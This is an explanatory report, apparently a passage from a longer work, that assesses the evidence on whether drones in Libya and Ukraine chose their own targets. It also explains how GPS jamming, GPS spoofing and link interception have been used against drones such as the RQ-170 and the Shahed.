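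Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". The motors, camera and explosive are the same and only the software settings differ, so someone filming from the ground would see the same dive. Video from the drone's own camera might show a box around the target, but the software could draw that box whether it had chosen the target itself or was following one the operator had chosen. If the video reached a ground station, the link was working at least until the picture stopped, so an operator could have been in control, but the video would not prove that one was.

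Other kinds of evidence could distinguish the two modes, but hardly any of it is public for Libya:

| Evidence | What it could show | What is public for Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from the drone or its control station | Which mode was on, and whether an operator confirmed the target | No known logs |
| Recordings of the radio link | Whether an operator could have chosen the target | No known recordings |
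| Software from a recovered drone | Whether the drone could search for and choose a target | Reports of wreckage, but no known analysis of the software |
| Operators' testimony | What they selected themselves and what they left to the drone | Only the panel's unnamed military sources, whose roles are unknown |
| Survivors' testimony | When and where a drone attacked | None in the panel's passage |

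A log would be the best evidence, but the explosion may destroy the drone's copy, and the armed force under suspicion holds the other. If a recording of the radio link shows that it was silent for the whole flight, nobody could have picked the target from the video. If the link failed only in the last few seconds, an operator may already have picked one. Software recovered from a wreck shows what the drone was able to do, but not which mode was on unless the settings survive too. Analysts have since examined drone wreckage from Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, for signs of AI guidance. Survivors can describe the attack but can hardly know whether an operator or the drone chose them.

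A convincing case would therefore need at least two of these, such as software that could choose targets and a log showing that no operator had confirmed the target. The same evidence would be needed to clear a falsely accused operator. Turkey and STM were better placed than the panel to know which mode the drones had used, but outsiders cannot check their denials.

### Since 2021

The case still appears to be unresolved in late 2026. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) lists the Kargu-2 among the leading weapons of its kind and notes that it was deployed in Libya. But it warns that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes of loitering munitions in combat.

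STM has since become much more open about autonomy. In 2025 it announced tests of a "fully autonomous" Kargu with a seeker for radio signals, intended for use against other drones. STM (2026) reported that 20 Kargus had attacked targets with live ammunition at a Turkish military exercise. Güleryüz, who had insisted in 2021 that an operator had to press the button, praised "the fully autonomous destruction of targets by our swarm". STM says the drones in its swarm system detect targets and divide the work among themselves.

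These are a manufacturer's claims about an exercise, where the organisers know what the targets are and can keep other people away. They make it more plausible that a Kargu can now choose a target, but they are weak evidence about the drones in Libya, whose software was six years older.

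## AI-guided drones in Ukraine: from holding a lock to choosing the target

The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence than Libya did on how far small drones select their own targets, because Russia and Ukraine launch enormous numbers of attack drones and take apart each other's wrecks. In most AI-guided attacks, a person still picks the target and the software only stays locked on to it. But both sides have tried out drones that reportedly chose their own targets, and Ukrainian investigators say that one of them killed three civilians in July 2026.

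### Finding an object and following it

An AI-guided attack drone carries a camera and a small computer, which runs a model trained to find objects in the camera's pictures. For the training, people draw boxes around the tanks, lorries and guns in thousands of images and label each one, and the model is adjusted until its own boxes and labels mostly match theirs. In flight, the model marks possible objects with boxes and gives each box a label and a score for how well the object fits that label. The software ignores boxes that score below a set cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more real targets but also lets in more false ones, much as with the threshold for Lavender's ratings.

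A second program, the tracker, follows one object from picture to picture. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes this as memorising an image of the target and locking onto it, even if it moves. The tracker doesn't need to identify the object, because it only has to find the same patch in the next picture. The steering resembles the Harpy's. The computer measures how far the object is from the centre of the picture and turns the drone to bring the object back to the middle.

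Distance affects recognition more than it affects tracking. Suppose a camera covers 60 degrees and its picture is 1,280 pixels wide. A lorry six metres long takes up about 7 pixels at one kilometre, 13 at 500 metres and 22 at 300 metres. A person half a metre wide takes up fewer than 2 pixels at 300 metres, so a drone with this camera would have to come much closer to recognise people. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

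Between finding and following, someone or something has to pick one of the boxes. If an operator does it, the drone is a homing munition. If the software passes the box with the highest score to the tracker, the software has selected the target. How much it has selected depends on what people had already settled before the flight:

| Arrangement | What a person chooses | What the software does | Kind of weapon |
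|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | The particular object | Follows it and completes the attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack on a site | A place, such as a depot or an air-defence position | Picks an object there | Depends on what the person knows about the site |
| Area search | An area and the categories to attack | Searches, and picks an object that fits | Autonomous |

### Jamming and terminal guidance

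Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Jammers are often close to what they protect, so the operator tends to lose the drone's video just before the hit. Terminal guidance addresses this problem because the operator has already chosen the target by then, on a tablet in a bunker that may be dozens of kilometres from the front, as Frontliner's *AI soldier* describes.

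Ukrainian companies sell terminal guidance as an add-on. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (2024) describes one module that could recognise seven types of target from 150 to 800 metres away and follow vehicles moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It could mark several objects at once, and the operator chose between them. Another Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, says its module costs from $150, adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone and makes hits two to five times as frequent. Even if hits only double, each one costs at least 40 per cent less. These are the seller's figures, but they help explain why armies want terminal guidance whatever they think of autonomy.

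An army can counter jamming and still have a person choose the target. Russia was the first to use large numbers of fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that nobody can jam. In 2025 it also began using mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals, and it relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. Both methods keep an operator watching the video, but a cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, and a mesh network needs other drones in the right places.

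The farther a drone is from its target when it loses its link to the operator, the greater the pressure to make it autonomous. If the link fails 300 metres from a lorry, the operator has already seen and chosen the lorry. At 30 kilometres, the operator can only give the drone a location, and the lorry may have left by the time the drone arrives. The drone can then attack fixed coordinates or use its software to look for a target. Flying without a link also helps to hide the operator's position, but nobody can call the drone off.

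### What Ukraine tested in September 2026

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry and Brave1, a government body that supports defence companies, had tested guidance modules from seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry's testers recommended buying their modules.

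The standard was not very high. If a module hits with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least two hits in three is:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

A module that hits half the time would have a 50 per cent chance of passing, rising to 78 per cent for one that hits 70 per cent of the time. Out of seven modules of the second kind, five or six would probably pass. The result is therefore what one would expect from modules that miss about three times in ten on a test range, probably without the smoke, trees and camouflage of the front.

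The ministry calls the last part of this test "fully autonomous", referring to the steering. Its description mentions one vehicle as the target, so the test shows that the modules can find and follow a vehicle, but reveals little about whether they would pick the right one out of several. The ministry also says that a human still decides whether to strike, which is easy to accept for terminal guidance but harder to interpret for the drones Ukraine sends further behind the front.

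### When the operator knows only the place

*ШІ проти ворожого тилу*, a report by Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, reproduces the ministry's June 2026 explanation of how AI helps its mid-range drones, which attack targets up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Russian forces often jam or falsify satellite navigation more than 50 kilometres beyond the front line, so the drone works out its position by matching the roads, rivers and buildings its camera sees to satellite pictures in its memory.

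When the drone nears the location its crew has set, the software takes over the controls and searches the video for the outlines of particular equipment. If the target is an air-defence position, the software identifies a launcher or a radar, locks onto it and steers the dive. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports that the software also compares shapes, surfaces and engine heat to avoid wasting the drone on a dummy.

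In this account, people choose the position and the software chooses a vehicle there. If reconnaissance has just photographed a single launcher at the position, the software has little to choose from, and the drone is close to a homing munition. If the photograph is a day old and the position is beside a busy road, the software may choose among vehicles that nobody has seen. The ministry's promise that a person decides on every strike could be true in both cases, because deciding might only mean ordering the launch. A commander who launches a Harpy also decides on a strike in that sense, without knowing what it will hit.

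Ukraine's Hornet drone seems to go further. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence information company, told the BBC that Ukraine can send hundreds of these drones towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and use AI to direct them onto Russian targets "as they find them". He added that the system learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Brown's description sounds like an area search, but it doesn't make clear whether an operator with a working link approves each target the software finds. If so, the Hornet would be semi-autonomous.

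### The V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that can "autonomously search for and select targets", according to findings published by Ukraine's military intelligence service in June 2025. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that Russian forces were actively using it near Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. The drone contains a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines with cameras. It has a wingspan of 1.2 metres and can carry 3.5 kilograms, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. It flies at 60 kilometres an hour for up to an hour, so its range is about an eighth of the Harpy's.

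The Washington think tank CSIS concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the V2U is "likely" a fully autonomous weapon in combat use, partly because Ukrainian technicians who examined V2Us found no communication parts that would let an operator control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to recognise objects. The analysts also noted that the drones kept flying where jamming was heavy, appeared to pick targets independently and used painted or other visual markings to coordinate in groups.

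Militarnyi's description conflicts with this, because it includes a two-way link over the mobile phone network. An operator could in principle receive video over that link and pick the target. Russia may have built versions with and without the link. Both descriptions would then be correct, but a wreck without a link would not show that other V2Us lacked one. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* is also more cautious than Ukrainian intelligence. It notes that the camera and computer may serve for navigation as well, and that the drone could find and attack soldiers by itself only if its models were well trained.

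The evidence of autonomy is still stronger for the V2U than it was for the Kargu-2 in Libya. Technicians have the aircraft, more than one group has published what was inside, and an operator cannot choose targets from a drone's video if the drone has no link. But no one has published an analysis of the software, which would show whether the V2U looks for any vehicle of a certain kind or flies to a spot that someone marked beforehand.

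### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, the British magazine New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Its main source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who had supplied the technology. He was speaking at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy.

He said that about two years earlier, a Ukrainian unit had launched ten quadcopters towards the front near the eastern towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets and attacked them. Nobody had a radio link to the drones or a picture from them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything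 will be dead". The unit then sent piloted drones to check the result and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry.

If the test happened as he described it, it was an area search, and the drones were fully autonomous weapons that attacked people, but the evidence is thin. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a detailed Lithuanian report on the article, notes that Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test, that he did not name the unit and that no footage of the attacks exists. The Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer questions about the test. The unit inferred what the drones had done from what the piloted drones' cameras showed afterwards. The sector was under constant fire, so artillery or an ordinary drone could have killed the same men. Pictures of the same ground from just before the launch would help to rule that out, but nobody has mentioned any.

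Even the date of the test is unclear. Lrytas places it during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but the one around Bakhmut took place in 2023. In mid-2024, two years before the article, Ukraine was defending Chasiv Yar against Russian attack. The reported number of dead also changed as the story spread. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives two, while other accounts give "several". Two months later, a more cautious article in the same journal, Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), traced the claim to Kokhanovskyy alone and noted that Kyiv had not confirmed it.

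Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine never used the method more widely because the government forbids it. Reports differ on what is forbidden. Lrytas writes that the authorities do not allow AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, that would rule out the terminal guidance that the defence ministry buys and promotes. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* limits the ban to attacks on soldiers. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* gives the most plausible version, that a person must take part in identifying and confirming the target. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment that had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved.

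Defence companies are discussing with the government whether to relax the rule, so a supplier has some interest in showing that his drones work without an operator. He also had reasons to keep quiet about a test that may have broken his country's policy. His account is plausible, since software could already recognise vehicles and people by then, but confirming it would require the unit's records or a second witness. Anthony King, a war researcher at the University of Exeter, doubts that armies gain much from such a mode for now. According to Glavcom, he thinks human control is still more effective as well as more ethical.

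### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The New York Times published an investigation of it on 24 August. About six Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing drones that Russia mass-produces, flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, and none transmitted a radio signal. According to the investigation, one drone's software chose a target during the approach, most likely the station's propane tanks.

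The drone did not reach them. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died of their injuries.

Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Jetson Orin computers, which sell from $249. The Russians had not encrypted the data, so the specialists could view the terrain images the drone used for navigation and read code that showed which kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack.

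Nearly all of this evidence reached the newspaper through Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The reporters saw the wreckage of two drones of the same kind and photographed the computers, which Nvidia confirmed were Jetson Orins. But Meduza's *NYT*, a summary by the exiled Russian news site, notes that the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nobody outside Ukraine seems to have published an independent analysis of the code. The physical findings are easy to check against other wrecks, so a false claim about missing antennas would be risky. The claim about propane tanks depends much more on the officials' word.

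A drone that has no antennas and sends no radio signals is not necessarily autonomous. An operator could steer it through a fibre-optic cable, though investigators would very likely have noticed the spool. It could also compare the ground with a stored picture of one particular building, as some cruise missiles have done for decades, and a person would then have chosen the exact target before launch. The code makes this less likely, because a drone that only had to match one picture would not need to recognise propane tanks in general. If the officials described the code correctly, the investigators have two independent kinds of evidence, the hardware and the software, whereas the UN panel on Libya published neither.

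### How much did the drone choose?

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Serhii Minaiev, the colonel in charge of the city's air defence, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that analysts worry machines are now left to interpret the laws of war.

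The accounts differ more on what the operators did. Hindustan Times writes that they chose only the area, which the drone had to search for any object of a kind it had learned to recognise. According to Meduza, they programmed it to fly to a specific target such as a petrol station, and the software chose the final point of attack. The Insider, another Russian outlet in exile, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* also describe a flight to one particular station.

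On that second account, a person selected the petrol station and the software selected an object inside it. Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon then depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. One argument for the station is that a bomb that hits the left half of a building instead of the right has not selected a target, and a planner who sends a drone to a petrol station presumably expects it to hit something that burns. But the software could apparently attack any object that looked like a propane tank, including one in the yard next door. Nobody could see what it had picked or stop it. People made most of the choice if the station was the only place nearby with such tanks, but if there were others, the drone fits the American and Red Cross definitions fairly well.

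The reports do not describe how many tanks were in the camera's view or what the drone would have done if it had found none. Those details would help settle the argument more than details of the hardware would. Bondar's description is defensible either way, because nobody approved the final target. Semafor's phrase about the laws of war goes too far, because a model that matches shapes does not interpret any law, and whoever programmed the flight had already sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

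The direct cause of the three deaths was the drone's collision with a building in its way, not its choice of target. A drone with ordinary terminal guidance might have hit the building too after losing its link. A pilot with a working video link would have had a better chance of seeing the wall or turning away from the people beside it. The case is therefore stronger evidence about having no one in control than about bad target selection.

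Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia since May, after months of trials with the V2U. The city now protects its propane tanks with plastic sheeting meant to confuse the drones' software. CSIS had already mentioned civilian casualties in connection with the V2U, which seems to conflict with the claim that Zaporizhzhia was the first documented case. Both accounts may be right, however, because casualties can include the wounded and "documented" may refer to the code that investigators could read this time.

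Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces had recently tested in Russian-occupied Crimea a system that selects its own targets. According to Tom's Hardware, the targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and Meduza says no deaths have been reported from these attacks. The trials are hard to reconcile with the official position that a person always decides, unless that decision is again the order to launch.

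### Interceptor drones

The same technology and time pressure apply in the air. Ukraine uses small, fast drones to bring down Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. A Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour. An interceptor chasing it at 250 closes a 500-metre gap in about 26 seconds, or about 4 seconds if the two meet head-on. An operator steering by delayed or flickering video can easily miss, so a camera and a tracker are well suited to guiding the final approach.

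In 2024, The Fourth Law was already preparing a version for interceptors of the module that Euromaidan Press described that year. It has since presented the Zerov-8, which dev.ua calls an autonomous interceptor. Dev.ua has also reported that Ukrainian interceptors began shooting down Shaheds autonomously, and that a Polish-Ukrainian gun turret catches small drones in a net without human intervention.

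The companies' announcements rarely make clear which of several things they mean by "autonomous." If an operator sees a Shahed on radar and sends an interceptor after it, the operator has selected the target, even if the drone does all the flying. If ten Shaheds approach and each interceptor picks one, the situation resembles that of a Phalanx crew switching on its gun to meet six missiles, and the definitions don't settle whether the interceptors are autonomous weapons. An interceptor that takes off and attacks without anyone's order would be an autonomous weapon on any reading.

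An interceptor's mistakes are less likely to kill civilians than mistakes in an attack on a street, because Ukraine has closed its airspace to airliners and a Shahed has a distinctive outline. The risk is that an interceptor could shoot down one of Ukraine's own aircraft, as Patriots did to friendly aircraft in 2003. Ukraine also sends helicopters and light aircraft after Shaheds, and its long-range drones fly in the same airspace. A camera close to the target should identify aircraft better than the Patriots' radar did, if developers train the model on friendly aircraft as well as Shaheds.

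### How many drones are involved

Nobody has published the share of Ukrainian or Russian drones that use AI guidance. Ukraine's ministry announced a tenfold increase in AI-guided strikes but gave no starting figure. Its totals for all drone strikes narrow the possible range a little. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) gives these totals as 105,800 in January and 200,218 in June. If September's total was about the same as June's, the AI-guided share grew about fivefold from January. A share of 1 per cent in January would have become about 5 per cent, and one of 10 per cent would have become 53 per cent. On the same assumption, January's share cannot have been above 19 per cent, because AI-guided strikes in September would then have exceeded the total for all drone strikes.

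These are successful strikes, and the share of launched drones that use AI guidance could be quite different. If it makes hits more frequent, as the manufacturers claim, its share of launches is smaller than its share of hits. In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts more than 70 AI systems in use and over 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones, but these counts do not show how many drones carry each system. The ministry wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front.

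Nearly all current use is terminal guidance. For drones that pick their own targets, the public record includes the V2U, some waves of Molniyas, the Crimean trials, the unconfirmed test with ten quadcopters, and 2023 reports, mentioned in Lrytas, of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles without human help. Even if many more cases have gone unreported, they would be a very small part of a war with 200,000 successful Ukrainian drone strikes a month. That could change quickly and with little outward sign. Once an army has put a camera, a computer and a trained model on every drone, it can let the drones choose their own targets by changing the software, and counting drones or strikes would not reveal the change.

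## The captured RQ-170 and the diverted Shaheds: attacks on navigation and radio links

Before a drone can choose a target, it has to reach the right place. Most long-range drones navigate by satellite, and many also send video to an operator and receive commands over a radio link. An enemy can interfere with the satellite signals or the radio link without touching the drone or its software. Drowning out a signal or watching a drone's video is much easier than taking over its controls, though news reports tend to call all of these hacking.

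### How a receiver gets a false position

A satellite-navigation receiver only listens. Each satellite in a system such as the American GPS broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance. Its own clock is not accurate enough for this, so the clock's error is a fourth unknown alongside the three coordinates of the receiver's position. It therefore needs at least four satellites:

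*dᵢ* = |*x* − *sᵢ*| + *cb*, for *i* = 1 to 4

Here *dᵢ* is the measured distance to satellite *i*, *sᵢ* is that satellite's position, *x* is the receiver's position, *b* is the error in the receiver's clock and *c* is the speed of light. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny change in timing can move the calculated position a long way.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are very faint at the ground. A jammer 20 kilometres from a drone is a thousand times closer than the satellites. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so at equal power the jammer's signal would be a million times stronger. The receiver then loses its position, but the drone's computer can detect the loss. A spoofer sends imitation satellite signals with different timings, so the receiver's usual calculations produce a wrong position with no sign of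 a fault.

The format of the civil GPS signal is public, so a skilled engineer can imitate it. Military receivers can use an encrypted signal, which outsiders cannot forge because they cannot predict its pattern. An attacker could record the encrypted signal and replay it, but the replay always arrives late, which limits the false positions it can produce. Encryption is little help against jamming, because an attacker can drown out a signal without knowing its pattern.

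Most military drones also carry inertial sensors, which measure every turn and acceleration and need no outside signal. A computer that compares their readings with the satellite position can detect when the satellite signal shows a turn the drone never made. But the sensors' errors add up. Infostart's *Az egész világ irigykedhet Ukrajna filléres „vaskupolájára”* (2026), a Hungarian news report on Ukrainian jamming, puts the error of Russian weapons that fall back on inertial sensors at up to 2,000 metres for every 100 kilometres. At that rate, a drone that loses GPS 10 kilometres from a power station could miss by 200 metres.

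### The RQ-170: a confirmed loss and an unproven explanation

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone that the CIA had been flying. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, an anonymous Iranian engineer who said he was studying the drone attributed the capture to Iran overpowering the GPS signal with one of its own, which made the drone land in Iran as if it had reached its home base. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) places the takeover above Kashmar, about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border.

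A senior American official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". According to Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane*, the US military blamed a malfunction but gave few details. In 2012 the navigation magazine Inside GNSS noted that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how the capture might have happened.

Independent specialists were doubtful but did not rule it out. Several American experts told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles. Others thought the method possible but would not have bet on it (Owano, 2011, *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*). Iran would have needed to track a stealth aircraft and get a false position past a receiver that presumably used the encrypted signal, without the inertial sensors revealing the deception. Jamming the encrypted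 signal might have made the drone fall back on the civil one, but whether the RQ-170 was designed to do that is not public.

The drone's condition doesn't show whether it was spoofed. *Drone Hack*, by the engineers Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, notes minor damage to the undercarriage, probably from a rough landing. Spoofing that led the drone to land on the wrong ground could have caused this, but so might a glide to earth after a fault. The US and Iranian governments agree that Iran got the drone, but the spoofing remains an unconfirmed claim.

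### What the Texas tests demonstrated

Six months later, Todd Humphreys, one of those three engineers, and his students at the University of Texas showed that false GPS signals could bring down a drone. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them to try it at White Sands, a missile range in New Mexico. The target was a small, university-owned helicopter drone. From at least half a mile away, the team made the drone's receiver indicate that it was rising straight up, so the autopilot descended to compensate.

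The team spent less than $1,000 on the transmitter, according to Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012). The article quotes the university's description of the test as the first "unequivocal demonstration" that spoofing could commandeer a drone. The officials who came to watch had been sceptical beforehand. The university's announcement, *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012), stressed the danger to civilian drones, because Congress had just ordered the aviation authorities to open American airspace to them by 2015.

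In June 2013 the team repeated the trick on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. The University of Texas at Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) describes how the students broadcast faint false signals from the upper deck, about 30 miles off the Italian coast. Humphreys told Inside GNSS that everyone aboard could feel the ship turn, while the chart display showed it sailing straight on. He added that the team could have done the same from miles away. That is plausible, but the test did not show it, because the transmitter was on board.

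Both results were demonstrated in tests that the targets' owners had agreed to. They show that a machine steering by civil GPS will follow a false position. This makes Iran's account of the RQ-170 somewhat more believable, because it answers the objection that an autopilot would never do this. But neither test involved an encrypted signal, the main obstacle for Iran. The yacht also had people aboard who felt the turn. A drone's inertial sensors would register such a turn too, but that helps only if its software compares their readings with the satellite position.

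### The Predator video

The best-known interception of a drone's radio link gave the attackers video but no control of the aircraft. In December 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been watching live video from American Predator drones, using commercial programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost $26 (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009, *Insurgents hack U.S. drones*). The drones sent their video without encryption, so anyone who picked up the signal could view it.

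The Pentagon confirmed the interception. *Militants Hack Unencrypted Drone Feeds* (Mark, 2009) reports that officials said there was no proof the militants had altered any flight or disrupted a mission. The militants could watch the video just by receiving what the drone was sending, but to steer the drone they would have had to send commands that it accepted as its operator's, which is much harder.

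Columbia University's *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009) suggests that the military may have left the Predator's video unencrypted because encryption was difficult when engineers designed the drone, and because of cost and the problem of distributing keys. Every unit that watches the video must have the right key, and the military must replace the keys if the enemy captures a receiver. The article still calls the breach shocking, because CBS News had reported that the Pentagon had known of the problem for at least ten years. A defence official said in *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) that the military had since dealt with it.

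Watching a drone's video can be useful even to someone who can't control the drone. A militant who sees his own house in the video knows to leave. More recently, pro-Ukrainian hackers followed Russian drone operators' video, flight plans and chats from at least mid-2025 until February 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus’s cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants* reports that the hackers could not control the drones, but passed what they saw to Ukrainian forces, who used it to intercept more drones.

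### How many Shaheds does Ukraine divert?

The largest known use of spoofing against weapons is Ukraine's defence against the Shahed, a drone whose basic version flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. Ukraine sends false satellite signals to turn the drones away from their targets (Euronews, 2024). Its air force counts a drone as "lost" if it neither reached its target nor was shot down.

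The 2024 figures below come from the air force. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* gives the October and December figures, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine sends Shahed drones back to Russia and Belarus using spoofing technology* gives the November figures. The July 2025 figure comes from the analyst Marcus Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol VII*, who also relies largely on air force reports. The last figure is an estimate by unnamed military experts in ABC Color's *Ucrania recurre a la guerra radioelectrónica para repeler los ataques aéreos rusos* (2026).

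| Attack | Drones launched | Shot down | Lost or diverted | Share lost or diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 | 23 | 22% |
| 26 November 2024 | 188 | 76 | 95 | 51% |
| 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 | 50 | 45% |
| 9 July 2025 | 728 | About 300 | About 415 | 57% |
| Attacks on Kyiv, early autumn 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | About 40% |

These figures come from selected nights and places, so they don't show a trend. They also include decoys, cheap drones without explosives that Russia sends to distract the defence. Welsch estimates that about half of the drones in mid-2025 were decoys. If the same was true in December 2024, all 50 of the lost drones could have been decoys. By the same estimate, the 728 drones on 9 July 2025 included about 364 decoys, so electronic warfare must have stopped at least 50 armed ones. Some drones are also lost because they break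 down. Later totals are even harder to interpret because the air force began to report "shot down" and "suppressed" drones together, as it did for the December 2025 attack described in Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025).

There is some evidence from outside Ukraine that the drones do go astray. The Hajun Project, a Belarusian monitoring group, counted 38 Shaheds entering Belarus on 24 and 25 November 2024, a record at the time. Belarus, Russia's ally, scrambled fighters in response, according to Euromaidan Press (2024). Jamming alone would hardly explain so many, unless the drones' routes already ran along the border. A drone that had only lost GPS on its way to Kyiv would drift by a few kilometres, and the border is some 90 kilometres north of the city.

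During air-raid alerts, spoofing often makes map applications on phones in Kyiv place their users in Lima, the capital of Peru. One of the systems responsible is also called Lima. Its maker, Cascade Systems, said in May 2026 that it had disrupted more than 20,000 Shaheds in eighteen months. According to Sutea's *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine*, Russia launched over 54,000 drones and decoys in 2025. At that rate it would have launched about 81,000 in eighteen months, so the company is claiming to have disrupted about a quarter of them. The claim is compatible with the air force's figures, but no outside party has checked it.

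Such a system is cheap by the standards of air defence. Cascade says each unit costs at most $68,000 and a large city needs 30 to 100 units, which comes to $2 million to $6.8 million. Infostart compares this with the price of a single Patriot interceptor.

The claims about missiles are weaker. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive* relays a Wall Street Journal report that two ballistic missiles aimed at a government building in Kyiv fell into the Dnipro river after a radio signal diverted them. ABC Color's article states that electronic warfare cannot stop ballistic missiles. Both could be right, because interference may divert a missile that corrects its course by satellite without preventing it from hitting the ground somewhere else.

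Officials have reported Ukraine's diversion of Shaheds, and observers in Belarus have partly confirmed it, but the exact share diverted is one side's claim. Russia uses the same methods. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia is redirecting Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace*, a French fighter shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June 2026, and Latvia blamed Russian electronic warfare for the drone's arrival.

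### What happened over Kyiv in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, after spoofing had made satellite guidance unreliable over Kyiv, Russia had operators steer Shaheds by radio, and the drones hit bridges and warehouses. Ukraine then set up a second system to jam the radio link. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that drones that lost the signal circled over the city trying to reconnect instead of falling, which gave the air defences more time.

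By December Russia had changed the drones again. When both signals were blocked, they now used inertial sensors to fly from their last known position to a point somewhere in the city. Beskrestnov said in UNN's *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system* that Russia was hitting the capital practically at random. At least 32 people died in Kyiv in one week.

These Shaheds fly towards a point that people set beforehand and don't look for a target when they get there, as Fakti.bg's *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine* explains, so they are not autonomous weapons despite the phrase "autonomous guidance". Beskrestnov also rejected Russian claims that Ukrainian interference makes drones fall on civilians, since a Shahed gets its height from an internal altimeter that jamming can't reach. That answers the claim about falling, but interference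 may still change where a drone hits, because spoofing is meant to move the point of impact. Still, it was Russia that sent the drones to a city and programmed them to attack even without an exact position.

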